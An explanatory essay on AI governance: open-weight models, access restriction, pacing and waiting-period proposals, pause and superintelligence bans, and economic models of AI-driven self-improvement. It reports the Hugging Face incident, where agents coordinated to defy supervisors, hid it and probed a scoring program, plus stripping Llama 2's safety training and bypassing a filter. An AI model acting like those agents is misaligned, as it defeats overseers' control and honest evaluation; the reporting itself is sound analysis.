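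Open-weight models are the most direct way to spread control of advanced AI. A small company or a university can run one without asking permission. Outside researchers can examine its weights, test how it behaves after further training and repeat each other's experiments, none of which they can do fully with a model they reach only through a company's website. Nobody can withdraw an open model. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight in June, including American ones with no foreign employees. A business running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept its model.

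Narayanan and Kapoor add a safety argument against letting only a few actors control AI. They think it makes society fragile, because many products then depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. They prefer to strengthen defences against attacks from any source. For example, software companies can fix flaws faster, and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order.

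People outside a company can scrutinise a closed model too. Amazon's researchers found the way round Fable 5 without its weights, and before the launch Anthropic had let the American and British governments and several private organisations test it for thousands of hours. But Anthropic decided who could test it and on what terms. A regulator with a legal right to inspect closed models could achieve much of what open weights achieve, as long as people trusted the regulator.

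### Replies about misuse

The first argument against open weights is that anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The developer of an open model also can't see what people are using it for, and can't fix a mistake once others have copies. Anthropic improved Fable 5's filter within weeks and every user got the new version, but Moonshot can't update the copies of its models that people have already downloaded.

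The risk of misuse also depends on the number of users. If three companies each have a 1 per cent chance of misusing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 3 per cent. If a thousand people have the model and each is a tenth as likely to misuse it, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. Letting everyone have a weapon that one person could use to kill millions is very hard to justify.

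Supporters of open models answer that this calculation includes only the attackers. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine or another model. They found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured this. Open models may also help defenders. Wide access could leave people safer overall where defence is quick and cheap, as when a company can fix its software with an update. But where defence is slow, as with a new virus, a small addition to the attackers' abilities could lead to many deaths.

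Whether a few actors or many should control advanced AI may depend on the capability. Developers can release a model that writes good software and withhold its ability to design pathogens, if they can separate the two. Developers that keep their weights private try to do this with filters, which are useless once the weights are public. Some researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data instead, but that is much harder for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

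Another compromise is to give some actors access before others. Under Glasswing, defenders got the model first and had time to repair their software before attackers could use something similar. How much time they have depends on how quickly others build comparable models.

### Whether restriction can hold

In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Epoch AI found that the best open models matched the best closed ones' scores 5 to 22 months later, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it used an index that combines many benchmarks and put the average gap at about three months. The methods differ, so the gap may not have shrunk as much as these figures suggest.

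Benchmarks can make followers look closer than they are, because a developer can train specifically for well-known tests. Benchmark comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so they understate the best laboratories' lead. A Chinese model had just matched a top American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks when the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back*. But the flaws in the Amazon report were relatively simple, so Kimi K2.7's success with them doesn't show that it could do what Mythos can. The evidence suggests that restricting a capability usually keeps it out of general circulation for between a few months and a year or two.

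Distillation shortens the delay. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, partly to prevent distillation. An executive expected the change to cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. But in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with it. In July members of both parties introduced a bill that would let AI companies share more information about distillation attacks, according to an announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

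A model that only a few dozen partners can use is much harder to distil than one with hundreds of millions of users. This is a reason to release models as narrowly as Mythos Preview, but a company that restricted all its best models this much couldn't earn enough to pay for the next ones.

Restricting access to a model fails as soon as someone steals it. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Frontier developers now take far more care, but they face more capable thieves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, described 38 ways to steal a model and judged that companies could not yet protect one against a determined effort by the most capable states. A state that stole a model wouldn't necessarily publish it, because it would have its own reasons to keep it secret. Such a theft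 would do more damage to a national project or to MAGIC, which are supposed to keep rival governments out, than to a scheme that only tries to keep a model from criminals.

Restricting chips would do much less to prevent misuse than to prevent a rival's intelligence explosion. A hacker who gets hold of a dangerous model may need to run only one copy, which takes a few expensive computers or a rented server. But a developer that wants to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers needs enormous data centres, which governments can find and count far more easily than they can find a copied file.

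## The case for slowing or stopping

If governments can find and count the largest data centres, they can use that knowledge to slow everyone down as well as to keep rivals out. People who favour slowing down disagree about how far to go. Some would set a speed limit, so that AI improves no faster than the work of making it safe. Others would stop frontier research until companies or governments have met certain conditions. Still others would ban superintelligence but leave people free to build weaker AI. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. A speed limit lets development continue unless somebody finds a problem, while a pause stops it until somebody shows that it is safe to go on.

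### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave all these people a concrete example. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their makeshift board. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents acknowledged to each other that they were going against their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide it. Axios says the agents were trying to find the answers to their assignment, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

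The incident shows that a frontier developer could lose control of its agents for days and take another week to find out, which is a strong argument for better security and monitoring. But the agents weren't trying to seize power on either account, and they weren't building a successor. The incident supports a ban on superintelligence only if one also believes that more capable agents would escape in the same way and that companies wouldn't fix the problem first.

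### Pacing the frontier

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress without stopping it. In late July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It begins by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, then warns that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which would affect the speed of progress in ways that are hard to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* describes the letter as a call for the ability to pace the frontier, which is a weaker request than an immediate slowdown.

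*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the letter's signatures from 28 July, lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signers' support is more telling than a petition from outsiders would be, because they work for companies that could lose money if AI slowed down. However, signing committed them to very little.

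Amodei turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same sort of access as employees, and that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has adopted the first measure on its own and begun working with evaluators.

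It may be hard to cooperate with China while restricting its access to chips. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on a conservative American website, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to the essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

### Amodei's five principles

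Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, outlines a law with five main elements:

1. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have to make serious incidents public.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks, even from internal use.
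3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors watch over banks.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. A government agency would set safety and security requirements for different levels of capability, and block any model that reached a level without meeting them.

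The last principle would let the agency block a model because it was too capable for the safeguards around it, without having to show that harm was imminent. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, which would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. A limit on capability avoids that problem but depends on tests that accurately measure what a model can do.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar idea on the same day. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they want to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each new threshold. They argue that even an AI trained to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions.

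Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm, as InfoCom explains. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that the reports and audits would constrain companies much. A company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and another for its own use, which he thinks Anthropic has already done in California. He also says that companies have not given their evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. If companies struggle to provide access they volunteered, a law would have to specify exactly what evaluators may see.

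### How a waiting period would work

Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. A company could finish and test a new model, but for two or three months its researchers would have to use older models to work on the next one. The law would probably include narrow exceptions for safety and security work, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei says that even this is enough to keep a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

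annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had worked out the details of a similar scheme a few weeks earlier. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints. It would send an auditor a hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Until it ended, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The auditor wouldn't need to hold the weights, because changing them would change the fingerprint. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

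Waiting 60 days to use a new model for research would usually set the research back by less than 60 days, because researchers could keep working with the old model. Suppose the new model would make them 20 per cent faster. In 60 days with the old model, they would do as much as in 50 days with the new one, so they would lose 10 days. If the new model would triple their speed, they would lose 40 days.

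Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest model of an AI takeoff. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

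The AI Futures Project has been badly wrong about the speed of progress before, so 126 days is only a rough guide. If it is about right, the wait would use up less of America's lead over China than one might expect from adding up the waiting periods.

Requiring a model to be at least 60 days old before it can help build the next one would matter most in a very fast intelligence explosion. It would limit development to about six such steps a year, however fast the models work, though each step could still be large.

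A company could avoid the wait by claiming that its new model wasn't significantly more capable than the last. annawang would penalise false claims and compare each new model with the last one that had completed the wait, so that a company couldn't avoid waiting by making a long series of small improvements. A company might also save fewer checkpoints, which would leave less to test.

Exceptions for safety work would create another gap, because a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning can also help train a better model. In annawang's scheme, further training of a checkpoint also doesn't count as using it, so a company could keep improving one model for months, perhaps with practice material the model had written itself. To catch any of this, evaluators inside the company would have to see which models its researchers were using and for what.

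The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the approach is far too weak. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car stopped. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to about 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed that to 85.

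### A pause until conditions are met

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but they didn't. Later that year Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a pause that would start when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer would stop some of its research and notify other developers, who would stop related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards.

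Some people now want to pause without waiting for a failed test. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The AI Futures Project also wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an American slowdown alone can't be enough, and the two countries will probably need an agreement. If America paused first, it would gain time and show China that it was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

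Any talks would have to be quick. America and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate their first limits on nuclear missiles, while America's lead in AI is probably less than a year. China might also conclude that America was pausing because it was afraid, and use the time to catch up.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the group published in July 2026, describes a successful agreement. In the story, America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would and sometimes try to thwart it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America and China set up a joint system to regulate AI. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the scenario includes a pause of a couple of years, and its writer found parts of the plan rather like a fairy tale. The plan still usefully describes what a government would have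 to do if it took the danger seriously.

The length of a pause depends on the condition for ending it. If the condition is that a new regulator has been set up, a government can easily check it, but the regulator's existence wouldn't make AI any safer. Christiano's condition is more relevant to safety, but there is no agreed way to tell when alignment is good enough. A vague condition could let companies resume too early or turn a pause into a permanent ban that nobody voted for.

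Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and he would have to rely on his other two arguments against a pause, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely.

### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. Because the prohibition could be lifted, the proposal is something like a pause, but it covers only superintelligence, so companies could continue to improve AI for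 medicine or engineering.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill, now before Congress as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, gives the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control.

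The pause would continue until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could dissolve them. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

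The bill's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, less than outside experts think GPT-4 needed in 2023. Hot Air quotes a critic who objects to the same figure in sample legislation that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. The critic puts today's frontier models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, and points out that California and New York set their limits at 10^26. A low threshold catches many models that nobody considers dangerous, but a high one would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year as algorithms improved.

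The definition of superintelligence is harder to apply. One part covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill's summary doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify. The other part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody can test directly.

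Supporters can reply that laws often begin with broad terms, which regulators then make precise. The new department could publish a list of tests and set a maximum score for each. It could also assess a system's ability to disempower humanity by testing separate skills, such as hacking and evading monitoring. But a definition this broad would still give the department enormous power before it had published any tests, and companies at risk of dissolution would want to know in advance what they may build.

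A national ban would leave other countries free to build superintelligence, so MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement. America and China would lead a coalition that limited the computation anyone could use to train a model, and they would track chips to check that members complied. The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer, because better algorithms could make that limit ineffective. People could keep using existing AI.

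MIRI's team accepts that the agreement might deprive its members of a technological lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets, but considers racing more dangerous. Policing research would be much harder than counting chips, though, and would restrict what scientists could study and publish.

People who want a ban got unexpected support on 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, published an essay on X. According to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and he called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that people need only make it safe. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous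 problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Wang considers AI research far less demanding than proving it. But a mathematician can check a finished proof, while a researcher who picks a poor direction may not find out for months.

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause and a ban. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang then pointed to a milder idea from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that laboratories should devote the vast majority of their computing power to customers instead of self-improvement. This is closer to pacing than to a ban, and it is weaker than it sounds because a company that doubled its computing power could do twice as much work on self-improvement without changing the share it gave to customers.

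### What people would lose by waiting

Better AI might cure diseases, and people will die if the cures arrive later. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. But lowering the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 8 million lives on average. A year's delay could therefore save more lives than it loses, even if it reduced the risk only slightly.

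This calculation favours a limited pause more than an indefinite one, because each further year of delay would lead to as many deaths as the first but would probably add less safety. It will not persuade anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is practically zero.

People could also keep using the AI they already have during a pause. Semafor's writer thinks existing models could support years of innovation and economic growth once there are enough data centres to run them. Many hospitals and businesses have barely begun to use these models, so people might lose little at first from a pause in frontier research. They would lose more as they ran out of new uses for the existing models.

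### Safety research during a pause

Stopping too early might make AI harder to control later. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against its careless or malicious use. If next year's models can do safety research twice as fast as this year's, a six-month pause next year would produce as much safety research as a twelve-month pause now. A pause could also leave a backlog of chips and untested ideas, which companies would use all at once when the pause ended. annawang worries about this, and so would restrict the use of new checkpoints without stopping the training of later ones.

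Choosing the best moment to stop would be hard, however. The models that could help most with safety research would also be the most dangerous if they were misaligned, and researchers might not notice the danger until it was too late. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. During a pause, researchers could still use existing models and spend more time studying how they fail. To prevent a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards, governments could also limit the growth of computing power and let companies resume in stages.

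### Companies and countries that don't comply

Any limit gives an advantage to those who ignore it. Amodei argues that the public would be in danger if even one American company abandoned its voluntary commitments, so he wants a law. Hot Air suspects that his real aim is to slow his competitors, and claims that many of the likely evaluators have close ties to Anthropic. Independent public evaluators would be sensible whatever his motives. The waiting period would also apply to Anthropic, and it would hurt the leading company most, because that company would be delaying the best model.

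Hot Air also points out that an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, and that a Chinese open-weight model released in November scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei's answer is the tighter export controls and better security he already wants. Mowshowitz thinks America's real lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially when judged by China's ability to advance the frontier by itself rather than follow.

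These answers work better for a short wait than for a long pause. A four-month wait might fit within America's lead, but the many years Lifland thinks necessary would not, and a permanent ban in one country would eventually leave the decision to other countries. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's answer to Amodei: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Sanders would need China to agree to such a ban.

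## Whether AI-driven research can sustain its own acceleration

The value of a few months' lead or a 60-day wait depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Economists have a simple model that compares the extra research AI can do with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Let A stand for software efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let S stand for the research input, which for now is just the number of researchers. The model assumes that

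growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, the same researchers make progress 29 per cent more slowly each time A doubles.

A company with only human researchers has to keep hiring to keep progress steady. The growth rate stays constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that A doubles λ/β times each time S doubles. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r.

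Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is larger than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up by itself. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI does all the research and the AI workforce keeps growing.

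With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A takes about 0.93 of the time of the one before. Growth therefore accelerates slowly at first. After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient, but the next doubling still takes half as long as the first did. Because the times keep shrinking, even infinitely many doublings would take only about fifteen times as long as the first. The model predicts infinite efficiency at that point, so some limit outside the model must take effect sooner.

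With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.86, r is about 0.7. Progress never stops, but each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last. After ten doublings, the next takes six times as long as the first.

Even this second company could progress very quickly in its first year, because switching from a few thousand people to a vast AI workforce raises S all at once. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog essay, describes a calculation in which r is 0.7 and AI still makes 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, without any new chips. The people who expect self-improvement to fizzle out and those who expect a huge burst of progress could therefore both be right.

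### Adding experiment compute

Researchers also need compute to run experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers what would happen if thinking became abundant. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computers, so more thinking wouldn't speed things up enormously.

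If labour can partly replace experiments, the research input is often written in the Cobb–Douglas form, S = L^α × E^(1−α), where L is labour, E is experiment compute and α is the weight on labour. When AI does the research on fixed chips, L rises with A but E does not, so S rises only as A^α. Progress then speeds up by itself only if r exceeds 1/α, rather than 1. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts α at about 0.55 in its analysis *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. That estimate raises the threshold to 1.8, so an r of 1.2 would be too low, and each doubling would take about an eighth longer than the last.

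But better software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, E also rises with A, and the threshold returns to 1. This would work as long as small experiments still predicted what would succeed in a large model. If experiments have to grow along with the models, the compute savings disappear.

The threshold also disappears if labour and compute are strict complements, meaning that each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and can do nothing without it. Suppose a company's chips could keep three times its present workforce busy. Automation could then at most triple S, which would make progress about 1.9 times as fast if λ is 0.6. After that, adding AI researchers would make no difference, even if the company could run them more efficiently. S would stay constant while ideas got harder to find, and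 with β at 0.5 each doubling would take 1.4 times as long as the last.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 for strict complements and 1 for a Cobb–Douglas production function. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits the research input, however much labour is added. At 0.5, with labour and compute weighted equally, unlimited labour would only double the research input. Above 1, a company could in principle replace experiments with enough thought.

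In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor by fitting two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean that limited compute does not cap research progress. The other model accounted for the yearly growth in the size of frontier experiments, and gave an elasticity of about zero, which would make compute and labor strict complements. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

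The recent growth in compute gives some reason to doubt the lower figure. Developers now have perhaps a hundred times as much compute as they had three or four years ago. If labour and compute could hardly replace each other, either extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing then, or much of the compute would be idle now for lack of researchers. It is hard to believe that extra researchers would have been useless, and the backlog of experiments suggests that the compute isn't idle.

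A fixed supply of chips could also limit progress by capping the size of training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that better algorithms improved pretraining efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some discoveries seem to help only in larger training runs, so new algorithms might stop helping a company that stopped adding chips. But training compute has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so researchers have had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for them.

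### What the estimates say

A 2024 study for Epoch AI by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used the history of several kinds of software to estimate r, and got roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Eth and Davidson compared growth in AI software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers and found that efficiency had probably grown faster, which implies an r above 1. A later Forethought model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

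These estimates may be too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. Compute for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so a calculation that counts only researchers attributes some progress to them that came from the extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by combining staff, experiment compute and the use of AI agents into one measure of research effort. They estimate that software efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has roughly tripled, so they put r at about 1.

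They also ask how much more capable a gain in software efficiency makes the models, and how much more research gets done with more capable models, rather than assuming that research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When r is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15 per cent.

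To estimate the figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear evidence that AI helped programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. By this estimate, the loop has about 56 per cent of the strength it would need. The fourfold figure is probably too generous, since it comes from a staff survey about a stronger model, Mythos Preview. Cunningham's team also thinks it is very likely too high.

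The result depends heavily on r. A newer estimate in the same paper is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. Using 10 instead of 3, and leaving the figure for research effort unchanged, raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, so the same 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

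In a METR note with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't seem to have changed their minds since. The September version of the paper still concludes that the loop is too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger, and METR's *Notes*, a running list of informal research updates, included no revision as of 16 November. But the September version predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the calculation leaves out the most important recent evidence.

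A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. At a strength of 0.56, each 1 per cent gain in software efficiency brings a further 0.56 per cent, which brings a further 0.31 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. If staff and chips kept growing as before, progress would accelerate until it was about 2.3 times as fast as it would have been without the loop, and then stop accelerating.

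The strength won't stay at 0.56. It could rise if better models take over parts of research that today's models can't do, or fall if AI exhausts the problems it is best at. If a piece of low-level code already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, for example, further research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but found almost none after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' improvements cost roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, but they are what we would expect if the loop produces a short spurt of progress.

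The growth model represents only one kind of capability, so it can't distinguish an explosion in all of AI's abilities from one confined to research that computers can check. Its simplest version also leaves out the investment loop, which would make the condition easier to meet but runs much more slowly than the software loop.

### Cotra's calculation

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed prompted another attempt to measure the loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from that doubling to how much AI must be helping each researcher. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Her argument goes like this:

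1. Overall progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must account for all the extra speed. They must therefore be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, and only labour has sped up, the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which is 4 to 9.
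3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, it may now be about 10.

For total progress to double, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds of progress, or three times as fast if they supply half. Cotra extends this range down to 2 because the overall speed-up may be smaller than METR thinks, or AI may have caused only part of the speed-up.

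An uplift of 10 is an extraordinary claim. It means that AI helps as much as if each researcher could do ten days of thinking and work, at the normal rate, for every day that passed outside, which is different from having nine assistants. Cotra points out that this is close to what Anthropic's own staff say. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the uplift keeps growing and each gain brings the next one sooner, leads to superintelligence within a year.

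The estimated labour uplift depends heavily on the starting figure, which is uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress was 1.3 times or 3 times as fast as before. Following the same steps, 1.3 implies an uplift of only 2 or 3, while 3 implies one of 16 to 25. The estimate also depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR's best guess is about 80 per cent, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* That would put the uplift at about 5 to 7 before allowing for harder ideas, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's guess.

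AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI in the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This was roughly when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method could therefore explain another doubling of the pace. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up of late 2025, but that AI is the main reason the faster pace has lasted.

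The second step assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, Redwood Research calculates that doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of about 5.3, which is within Cotra's range. It also considers weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would require uplifts of about 4 and 21 respectively. The AI Futures Project's model requires an uplift of about 8. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card was far more conservative, suggesting that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift of 4, or about 40. Either Anthropic's model of research was far off, or its survey measured something other than labour uplift.

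The estimate of 10 for today looks low given her other assumptions. If research effort has to triple every year to keep progress steady, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a company would need a labour uplift of 12 by the end of six months to improve algorithms twice as fast over that period, and 81 to improve them three times as fast. An uplift of about 10 therefore fits only the lower end of her range, or an AI-driven speed-up that began only a few months ago.

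The staff reports don't settle the matter, because METR collected them through interviews and informal Slack polls. Someone asked how much slower last week's work would have been without AI may truthfully answer "twelve times", even if much of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick. Redwood Research suspected that the earlier fourfold figure had this problem and guessed that the true labour uplift at the time was about 1.55. Thomas Kwa, a METR staff member, gave a higher estimate in July. He argued that the uplift from coding agents alone was plausibly more than 2, because Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI.

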